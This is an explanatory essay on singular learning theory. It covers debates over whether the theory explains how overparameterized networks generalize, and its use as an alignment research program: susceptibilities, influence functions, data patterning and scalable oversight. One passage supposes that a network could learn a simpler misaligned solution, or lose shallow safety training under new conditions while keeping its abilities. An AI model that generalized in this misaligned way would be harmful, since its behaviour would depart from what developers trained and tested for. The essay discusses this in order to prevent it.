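Ege Erdil, in *My impression of singular learning theory*, argues that the theory's main lesson about simplicity needs no algebraic geometry. A computer stores weights with finite precision, so a network has finitely many settings, and in principle one can count how many compute each function. Erdil calls a function simple if many settings compute it. If SGD samples settings with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the loss and $\beta$ depends on the learning rate, then it reaches a function with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$ times that count. Among functions with equal loss, training is therefore more likely to reach those that more settings compute.

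Erdil expects simple functions to have the most weight settings, because a simple function needs only some of the bits in the weights and leaves the rest free. If one function fixes 100 bits and another fixes 110, the first has 1,024 times as many settings. Training would then approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.

Functions with many parameter settings are simple relative to the architecture, because if a function takes up a share $2^{-k}$ of all settings, a code based on those shares describes it in about $k$ bits. The converse, that simple functions have many settings, depends on the architecture, and Erdil assumes one flexible enough to make it true. His claim about SGD is also an assumption, since batch noise doesn't generally produce that distribution.

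In the comments, one reader replies that the count would be very hard to calculate because it depends on the details of floating-point arithmetic, whereas the volume definition of $\lambda$ is nearly equivalent and requires only calculus. Another agrees that the idea of a bias towards simple functions dates from the 1990s, and says the theory adds that volume concentrates near singular points as the tolerance shrinks.

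A third reader gives the example $f(x)=abx$ with a true function of zero. The settings with $a=0$ or $b=0$ form a cross and all compute the same function, so Erdil's complexity is the same at all of them, but singular learning theory singles out the crossing at $a=b=0$. Erdil answers that the crossing also stands out in the discrete picture once nearly identical functions count as one. If any slope below $10^{-6}$ in size counts as zero, and $a$ and $b$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, then 69% of the settings that compute "zero" have both weights within 0.1 of zero, although that region contains only 10% of the cross's length. Erdil's own estimate is too strong, because he puts almost all of these settings within about the square root of the slope tolerance, here 0.001, and only 7% have both weights that close to zero.

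So Erdil is right that counting captures the basic effect. At a fixed precision, the count is more informative than $\lambda$ because it includes the constant that $\lambda$ leaves out. The learning coefficient describes how the count changes with precision, and researchers can estimate a local version of it without listing all the settings. The local version can also distinguish between settings that compute the same function. Erdil asks why anyone who cares about generalization would need that. The reader answers that training stops before it converges, and a setting slightly away from the crossing computes a function closer to the right one than a setting the same distance from the end of an arm does.

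Erdil also objects that if smoothness were essential, networks should generalize worse when their weights are stored with fewer bits, and he sees no sign of that. This objection counts against taking the limit of infinitely small errors, but not against using volumes at tolerances coarser than the rounding.

Neither approach guarantees that the favoured functions are simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Joar Skalse raises this objection with a polynomial model. Another example is the model $f(x)=(s+a^3)x$, where $s$ is a fixed number with 1,000 random digits. When the true slope is $s$, $K$ is proportional to $a^6$ near $a=0$, so $\lambda=1/6$. For every other slope, including zero, $\lambda=1/2$. The function with the lowest $\lambda$ therefore has a short description only if $s$ is already given as part of the architecture.

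## Whether the theory explains generalization in overparameterized networks

A neural network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 labelled images to classify new images of handwritten digits correctly. The same network can fit random labels, so many of the functions that fit the correct labels would fail on new images. Daniel Murfet asks separately how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on natural data.

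In singular learning theory, the $\lambda/n$ law for Bayesian prediction error explains how overparameterized networks can generalize. Since $\lambda$ can be far below half the parameter count, a huge model need not overfit. Murfet considers this question close to settled, apart from doubts about sample size, SGD and relatively finite variance. But the law doesn't explain why $\lambda$ should be low for networks trained on photographs or text.

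### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory can't explain generalization in neural networks. How a learner behaves on new data depends on its inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. In a Bayesian learner, the prior and the parameter-function map determine this bias, and Skalse thinks the theory abstracts away from both. The theory's theorem then guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own prior, which he calls "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". Someone still has to show that this prior suits the problems people want to solve.

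He also considers infinite data the easy case. Classical learning theory covers any classifier that minimizes training error and has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way). With enough data, its error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest its model can achieve. This settles the infinite-data limit, but the bound isn't useful for the digits, because a network that can fit random labels on 50,000 images has too high a VC dimension. The puzzle is about small datasets, where inductive bias still matters.

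Skalse also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior. His example is the loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$, which is zero on a cross but isn't analytic. On the square from $-1$ to $1$, only about 10% of the low-loss area has both coordinates within 0.1 of zero, however small the cutoff for low loss. For the analytic loss $x^2y^2$, that share rises towards 100% as the cutoff shrinks. So he is right that crossings don't dominate in general. But if a network's output changes smoothly with its weights, its squared error can't grow linearly away from its minimum the way his loss does.

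### The 15-parameter polynomial

Skalse's main example is a model whose lower-order coefficients are products of more and more parameters:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The training data consist of one point, $(1,1)$, which the functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit. The constant is intuitively the simplest. Skalse claims that $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the model is therefore biased towards complexity.

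He doesn't calculate the learning coefficients, but they follow from the rules for sums and products. Suppose the inputs take at least five different values, so that the data determine all five coefficients of the polynomial. Then $K$ lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in those coefficients. A coefficient whose true value is 1 contributes $1/2$ to $\lambda$. One whose true value is zero also contributes $1/2$, however many parameters are multiplied together in it, because a product of squares such as $\theta_2^2\theta_3^2$ has $\lambda=1/2$. The extra parameters change only the multiplicity $m$. A product of $k$ parameters adds $k-1$ to $m$ when the product's true value is zero.

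| True function | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^4$ | 5/2 | 11 |
| $x^3$ | 5/2 | 10 |
| $x^2$ | 5/2 | 9 |
| $x$ | 5/2 | 8 |
| $1$ | 5/2 | 7 |

With Skalse's single data point, even the multiplicity doesn't distinguish them. If every input is 1, the only condition for optimality is that the five coefficients add up to 1. The derivative of their sum with respect to $\theta_1$ is always 1, so the optimal set is smooth, with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$ at every point.

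Skalse is still right that the model is biased toward $x^4$ over the constant, but a difference in $\lambda$ does not cause this bias. If each parameter is drawn uniformly from $[-2,2]$, the five coefficients are about 51 times as likely to all fall within 0.01 of those of $x^4$ as within 0.01 of those of the constant. Both functions fit $(1,1)$, so the posterior keeps roughly this ratio.

His conclusion that this model should generalize worse than one without redundant parameters also fails for large $n$. An ordinary quartic polynomial has five parameters and $\lambda=5/2$, so the two models have the same leading excess error, $5/(2n)$. The ten extra parameters do not increase the error at this order, and Murfet uses this effect to explain how overparameterized models can generalize.

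Skalse adds that the example extends easily to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. But if the coefficient of each lower power gets one more factor, as in the small version, 500,000 parameters make only about 1,000 coefficients, and 50,000 points at different inputs determine them all. A larger version would need a different pattern for the data to leave the polynomial undetermined. One reader also questions his use of polynomials as the contrast to networks, since polynomial regression often shows double descent, where adding terms beyond the number needed to fit the data lowers the test error again.

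### A low λ for the less simple function

A smaller model repairs the argument:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2^3.$$

Suppose the inputs include at least two different absolute values, so the data determine both coefficients. If the true function is $x^4$, then $K$ is comparable to $(\theta_1-1)^2+\theta_2^6$, and $\lambda=1/2+1/6=2/3$. If the true function is the constant 1, $\theta_2$ must be near 1, where $\theta_2^3$ has a nonzero slope. Each parameter contributes $1/2$, so $\lambda=1$.

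Once $n$ is large, the model needs a third less data to learn $x^4$ than to learn the constant to the same excess error. Under a flat prior, the parameter settings that put both coefficients within 0.01 of their targets take up 65 times as much volume for $x^4$ as for the constant. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the ratio is about 1,400. Replacing $\theta_2^3$ with $\theta_2$ removes the difference, although the model can still represent the same functions when $\theta_2$ is unrestricted.

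Skalse's general point still holds because the link between low $\lambda$ and simple functions depends on the parameterization. For example, cubing $\theta_1$ instead gives a model that favours the constant.

### The replies

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputes the premise that the theory abstracts away the prior and the parameter-function map. The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution, and it determines the average prediction error of a Bayesian learner. This is a result about generalization, but it applies to good and bad parameterizations alike, so it isn't specific to neural networks. Forré suggests that people in deep learning want to know something the theory doesn't currently provide.

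Dmitry Vaintrob compares the theory to the rule that light takes the locally fastest path through a medium. That rule is informative even when the path isn't simple. He thinks one should understand a network's inductive bias in terms of its weights, and that the Kolmogorov complexity of a function has little to do with how a network learns it. Skalse answers that people count a network as generalizing well only if its inductive bias matches their own expectations about the world. In the $\theta_2^3$ model, for instance, the geometry shows a bias toward $x^4$, but whether that helps depends on how often the true function resembles $x^4$.

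Skalse was responding partly to Liam Carroll's post on neural networks and Occam's razor. Carroll calls the polynomial example pathological and expects $\lambda$ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably correlated in practice. He adds that a regular model can also represent simpler functions, by setting some coefficients to zero, but its posterior doesn't concentrate on them as a singular model's can.

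Another reader gives a mechanism for the correlation. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the kink between them disappears, and its position can move as far as the next kink without changing the function. Simpler functions therefore leave more parameters free to vary. Skalse accepts that this is probably true of networks and that low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in them, but he objects that the theory's general theorems don't prove it.

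Murfet concedes most of this. He says that the known coefficients for tanh, ReLU and deep linear networks are far from explaining why networks generalize on natural data, and that nobody has defined "natural". He calls Skalse's criticism of the public messaging fair, and says he has met people who believed the theory had resolved the question. He sees its present value in studying phase transitions and emerging structure. But the summary of a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still includes the claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalize.

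According to Murfet, the theory reduces the problem of explaining generalization to explaining why $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are all low for networks on natural data. At a given sample size, the Gibbs generalization loss depends only on these three quantities to leading order.

### What a proof would need

Skalse's own explanation is that networks have exponentially more weight settings for low-complexity functions, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. Ard Louis (2024) reports some support for this approach. A generalization bound based on how often random weights produce each function gave fairly tight predictions for trained networks on three standard image datasets. The bound also tracked the rise in error as more labels were randomized, but its proof covers only exact Bayesian training.

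A reader of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out that the first part isn't specific to networks either. As in Erdil's counting argument, a function that many weight settings produce has a short description relative to the architecture. If the parameter-function map itself has a short description, a function that needs 1,000 bits to describe can't have a share of parameter space much above $2^{-1000}$. This holds for polynomials as well as networks. It is only an upper limit, so a function with a 20-bit description could also have a tiny share. Networks must have fewer simple functions with tiny shares than other models do, and the argument doesn't show why.

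Zach Furman agrees that networks are biased towards simple functions, largely for reasons that come from singular learning theory, but warns against making the claim a tautology. It becomes one if "simple" just means "taking up a lot of parameter space". A proof therefore needs a measure of simplicity defined without reference to the network's own volumes, such as the length of a program or the size of a circuit. It would have to establish three things:

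- **About the network:** every function that is simple by this measure has a large enough share of the prior, at the precision that a realistic dataset can resolve.
- **About the data:** simple functions of this kind predict natural data well.
- **About training:** SGD reaches these functions about as often as the posterior favours them.

The bound $\lambda\le d^*/2$ for wide ReLU networks is partial progress on the requirement about the network. Here $d^*$ is the number of weights in a narrower network that computes the true function. With 500,000 weights, 50,000 observations and $d^*=5{,}000$, the leading excess error is at most 0.05, compared with 5 if every weight counted. The bound leaves out constants, which may matter at this sample size. It also assumes that a small network describes the data. When a reader made a similar argument about surplus units, Skalse asked whether this amounts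 to assuming that a network's bias matches the world. It does, at least in part, but "small networks predict natural data well" is more specific than "networks have a good prior", and it can be tested.

### Work since 2025

Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) makes the requirement on the network more precise. It gives an error bound for Bayesian learning that holds for any number of observations and doesn't require them to come from a fixed distribution. Choose any setting $w^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $2^{-C}$ be the share of the prior whose log probabilities, in bits, stay within $\varepsilon$ of those of $w^*$ on every possible input. Over $n$ observations,

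$$\text{total loss of the learner}\le\text{total loss of }w^*+n\varepsilon+C.$$

The proof discards every setting outside that share. Each remaining setting gives the observed labels at least $2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives them, and together these settings hold a fraction $2^{-C}$ of the prior. $C$ contributes $C/n$ bits per observation, so keeping its contribution below 0.1 bits with 50,000 observations requires $C$ to be below 5,000 bits.

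The missing step is a conjecture that relates $C$ to program length. If a program of $\ell$ bits predicts the data within fixed limits on time and memory, the network should do as well, apart from an extra loss of $\ell$ bits and a constant that depends on the architecture. The Goodfire post says the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because polynomials also satisfy the post's definition of a network. The conjecture might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since they can simulate a general-purpose computer with bounded resources.

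An attempted proof for these transformers failed because of unused neurons. Suppose each bit of the program takes one ReLU neuron. A short program leaves many neurons unused, but their weights aren't completely free, since the biases must stay low enough to keep the neurons inactive. A program of length $\ell$ then counts as a multiple of $\ell$ bits, so if the multiple is 3, a 1,000-bit program counts as 3,000 bits.

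Networks also learn some simple rules badly. A participant in the discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* gives the example of parity, where the label is the XOR of an unknown subset of the input bits. With 100 input bits, the subset can be specified in 100 bits, and linear algebra can usually find it from slightly more than 100 random examples, but networks struggle to learn the rule. The cause may be gradient descent rather than the prior, but any general theorem about trained networks has to allow for this failure.

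Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) develops the related hypothesis that training searches for compact programs by tractable means. He presents it as unfinished and suggests singular learning theory as one tool to make it precise.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), a blogger who had reviewed the paper still judged an account of why SGD generalizes in overparameterized networks to be "far from established". When a reader asked whether singular learning theory had already provided one, Murfet answered that it hadn't, though he expects the posterior probabilities of regions of parameter space to turn out to govern much of what SGD does. Another commenter replied that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some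 solutions, but not that those solutions are good ones.

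## Singular learning theory as an alignment research program

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. Developers work on it mostly by choosing training data, but they can't reliably predict what a network will learn from a given dataset. Singular learning theory describes which solutions are most probable under Bayesian learning and how this depends on the data, so some alignment researchers hope to use it to predict and control what networks learn.

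### How the theory reached AI safety

Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer and opened Watanabe's 2009 book while looking for a mathematical way to study deep learning. In his AXRP interview, he recalls thinking at first that geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics. In 2020 he, Susan Wei and their colleagues made the case for the theory to deep learning researchers in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later asked him what the theory could contribute to alignment, he said he didn't think it was useful.

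By mid-2023 he had changed his mind. He thought researchers could use the theory's phase transitions to study how structure forms in a network, much as developmental biologists study organisms. A week-long meeting in Berkeley that summer introduced the theory to people working on AI risk. In July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research agenda based on this idea. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) describes the agenda's aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

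Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and had eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. In 2026, members of Timaeus and of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and Murfet is one of its founders. The founders launched it as Sequent but renamed it two weeks later, after learning that another startup had the same name. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities.

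Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then granted Resolution $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Only part of this is for singular learning theory, one of several research areas Resolution plans to cover.

### From training data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for the program. The training data and the architecture determine the shape of the loss surface. That shape and the optimizer determine the course of training. The course of training determines the network's internal algorithms, which determine how it behaves on new inputs. Most alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on human preferences, change only the data, so they control those algorithms only indirectly.

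Tests can't fully make up for this. Two networks can perform equally well on every available test and still work differently inside, so they may behave differently when used in new situations.

The singular model selection principle suggests how this could go wrong. Suppose one solution is aligned but complex, and another is misaligned but simpler. In the earlier worked example, the posterior put more weight on the simpler solution, despite its higher loss, until about 9,100 observations. So a network could learn the misaligned solution even from data that correctly specify the aligned one, although more data would eventually correct the mistake. If the two solutions fit the data equally well, more data of the same kind would only shift more weight to the simpler one, and developers would need different data.

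This failure is possible but not predicted. The argument assumes that SGD roughly follows the posterior and that the misaligned solution has the lower $\lambda$. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values are complex, so many datasets may also allow simplistic and dangerous solutions. But nobody has measured $\lambda$ for an aligned and a misaligned solution to the same realistic task.

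Murfet has a related worry that a network may learn the patterns behind its abilities more deeply than those behind its alignment. Arithmetic, for example, explains many different observations, whereas the behaviour that safety training adds may explain comparatively few. When conditions change, the network might lose the shallower patterns, and with them its alignment, while keeping its abilities. Deep linear networks do learn the strongest patterns first, but that doesn't show that the patterns learned later are more fragile. Murfet thinks singular learning theory might eventually help by measuring which structures in a network are deep and which are fragile, but he calls that a motivating story without much support so far.

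If the program succeeded, it would help developers predict and influence how a network generalizes beyond its training conditions. It wouldn't settle whose purposes an AI system should serve, a question that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a network or one of its parts. A susceptibility measures how a part responds to a small change in the data, which gives a much more detailed picture. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace a small share $h$ of the data distribution with another distribution and follow the posterior average of some quantity $\phi(w)$:

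$$\chi=\frac1{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L].$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new distribution minus the loss on the old one. The covariance is over the original posterior, so it can be estimated without retraining the network or resampling for each change in the data. The formula holds because changing the data multiplies the posterior density by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, up to normalization.

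To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues let $\phi$ be the rise in average loss when only that head's weights vary. To study a token in its context, they let $\Delta L$ be the loss on that token minus the average loss. They then:

1. run an SGLD chain near the trained weights for each head, with all other weights fixed;
2. record $\phi$ and the loss on every chosen token at each step;
3. calculate the covariances and put them in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each head;
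4. use principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation in the table.

To see what the sign of $\chi$ means, suppose a head has a single weight $v$, the average loss is $\tfrac12v^2$, and the loss on one token is $\tfrac12cv^2$. With no pull towards the trained weights, $\chi=-(c-1)/(2n^2\beta^2)$. This is negative if $c>1$, which means that disturbing the head harms the prediction of this token more than the average prediction. Baker and colleagues say that a head with negative $\chi$ "expresses" the token and one with positive $\chi$ "suppresses" it. But $\chi$ is also positive for $c$ between 0 and 1, where disturbing the head still harms the prediction, so "suppresses" can just mean that the head helps less than average.

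They tested the method on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier LLC studies:

| Component | Share of variation, layer 1 | Share of variation, layer 2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Separates word endings from word beginnings |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Separates the induction circuit from the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

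In the second component, the five heads in the known induction circuit all had positive weights and the other 11 had negative ones. If the signs in each layer were random, the chance of this split would be about 1 in 16,000. The circuit also appeared in the second component of three more networks trained from different seeds. This is good evidence that susceptibilities detect real structure, although the component is so small that a researcher who didn't know about the circuit might have ignored it.

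*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Its map of 780,000 tokens, arranged by their susceptibilities, contains hundreds of clusters, including ones for sentence openings, mathematics and code. Wang and Murfet report that half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders, a more common interpretability tool, find in the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement is informative because sparse autoencoders use the network's activations, while susceptibilities use its response to changes in the weights.

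### Bayesian influence functions

An influence function estimates how giving one training example more weight would change a network's prediction on another example. The classical formula is

$$-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the training example, $\phi$ is the loss on the other example, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. In a singular model, $H$ may have no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi)$ instead, with the covariance taken over SGLD samples near the trained weights.

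For one weight with total loss $\tfrac12av^2$, the posterior variance is $1/a$. If the two examples' losses have slopes $g_i$ and $g_j$, the classical and Bayesian formulas both give $-g_ig_j/a$. If the total loss is instead $nv^4$, the classical formula divides by zero, but the posterior variance is about $0.34/\sqrt n$, so the Bayesian formula still gives a finite value.

Kreer and colleagues checked the method by retraining small image networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing the resulting losses with the method's predictions. The method predicted the losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula, but took around five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

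On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC requires a lot of computation up front, so the advantage shrinks with more queries. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison covered speed but not accuracy. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the Bayesian method linked words with similar meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", but these plausible links don't show that changing the training data would have the predicted effect.

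### Patterning

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in the opposite direction, to choose data that should produce a desired structure. Let $\mu$ be a list of posterior averages that describe the network's structure, and let $h$ be a list of changes in the weights on different kinds of data. For small changes, and apart from a constant factor,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh=\chi^\dagger\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

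Under the linear approximation, the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ of $\chi$ gives the smallest change in the data that brings $\mu$ as close as possible to the target. Changing a structure that barely responds to the data requires a large change in the data, for which the approximation may fail.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit. They retrained the 3-million-parameter language model with weights of 0, 1, 2 or 4 on the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit, using four random seeds for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form earlier, and networks trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The experiment tests whether the method works but not whether it is needed, because a researcher who knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences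 could have increased the weight on those sequences directly.

The bracket experiment is a harder test because two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for sequences that affected the two solutions differently. They then added sequences like these to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version. The score below is the average accuracy on sequences where the two rules disagree, so 1 means a network checks nesting and 0 means it only counts brackets.

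| Training data | Mean score | Change in the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 | Falls for both, most for nesting |

Both sets of sequences moved the score in the intended direction, though neither included a sequence on which the rules disagree. This is relevant to alignment because developers may also be unable to include the cases that matter most. The LLC changed as predicted for the first set but not for the second, which should have raised the LLC of the counting solution.

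Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility follows the average of the old loss, while the new LLC estimate uses the new loss, and the two can change differently. In the one-weight example, adding more of a token with $c>1$ lowers the average of the old loss but leaves the LLC at 1/2. If the sampler also pulls the weight towards its trained value, the estimated LLC rises. The sign of a susceptibility therefore doesn't determine whether the LLC will go up or down.

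Applying this to alignment would also require examples of both aligned and misaligned networks. Wang and Murfet had networks that used each algorithm and a test that distinguished them. Developers have no comparable collection of advanced systems, and if they had a reliable test for telling aligned systems from misaligned ones, they would already have solved part of the problem.

### Kosoy's reservations

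The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the agenda of Hoogland and colleagues and called it one of the most interesting in the field, but she thought it put too much emphasis on phase transitions. Understanding generalization matters for alignment whether or not networks learn in sudden stages, because developers need to know when good behaviour in training will carry over to new conditions.

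She also identified two missing pieces in the theory. One is a link between Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, and a practical algorithm such as SGD. The other is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. She thought that with both, it would become the natural theory for understanding deep learning.

Later work has partly addressed her point about emphasis, because susceptibilities and influence functions don't depend on phase transitions, but the missing pieces have not been supplied. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis and count their retraining results as further evidence for it. That evidence is indirect, because changing the data changes the loss surface for any optimizer. Murfet also said in 2024 that it was unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models, whose loss curves mostly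 look smooth.

### Scale and time

Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its main concerns about tractability. A few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent estimates. But consistent estimates can all share the same error, and their accuracy has been tested against exact values only on much smaller models. The patterning experiments used models far smaller than those in the accuracy tests.

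Timaeus also hoped to demonstrate safety improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. More than a year later, the founders of Resolution wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

They also think that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, which leaves little time for a theory with so many open problems. They propose automating much of the research with AI systems, using mathematics and experiments to catch different kinds of error. They admit that this may not work in time, since current systems make mistakes and lack the judgment of the best researchers. They also don't think any single line of research is highly likely to succeed, so Resolution is funding several.

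Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two more objections, that alignment may not require a deep understanding of generalization and that such an understanding may be out of reach. They answer that people shouldn't expect to handle a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical understanding of it, and that a project can be necessary even if it is hard. These are reasons to try to develop the theory, but they don't show that it can succeed.

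### Whether the theory could speed up dangerous AI

A better theory of learning could help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Murfet thought this risk depended on what limits AI progress. If progress will stall without a deeper theoretical insight, singular learning theory might supply that insight and bring dangerous systems closer, but if scaling existing methods is enough, the theory adds little to the danger. In 2024 he thought the research was worth doing because capabilities had needed almost no theory, whereas alignment might be impossible without it. He said he would reconsider if progress plateaued.

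The rapid improvement in coding and mathematics that Resolution's founders describe fits his second case. But the tools are also risky, because a method for choosing data to produce a desired structure works for any structure, including one that makes a system more capable. Resolution plans to review its work for possible misuse and then, by default, publish it openly.

### When to intervene, and what to aim for

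Even if all the tools worked, someone would still have to choose $d\mu_{\text{target}}$. This was easy in the bracket task because Wang and Murfet knew which algorithm they wanted. Resolution's founders write that the theory might provide "the knobs" for influencing a model but "not the settings for those knobs". The theory could show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

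The founders hope that scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising systems whose work humans can't easily check, will supply the settings. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. Game theory may show that honest debate is an equilibrium, but this is useless if training never reaches it, so the founders want to use learning theory to determine which equilibria training can reach. So far this is a research plan with no reported results.
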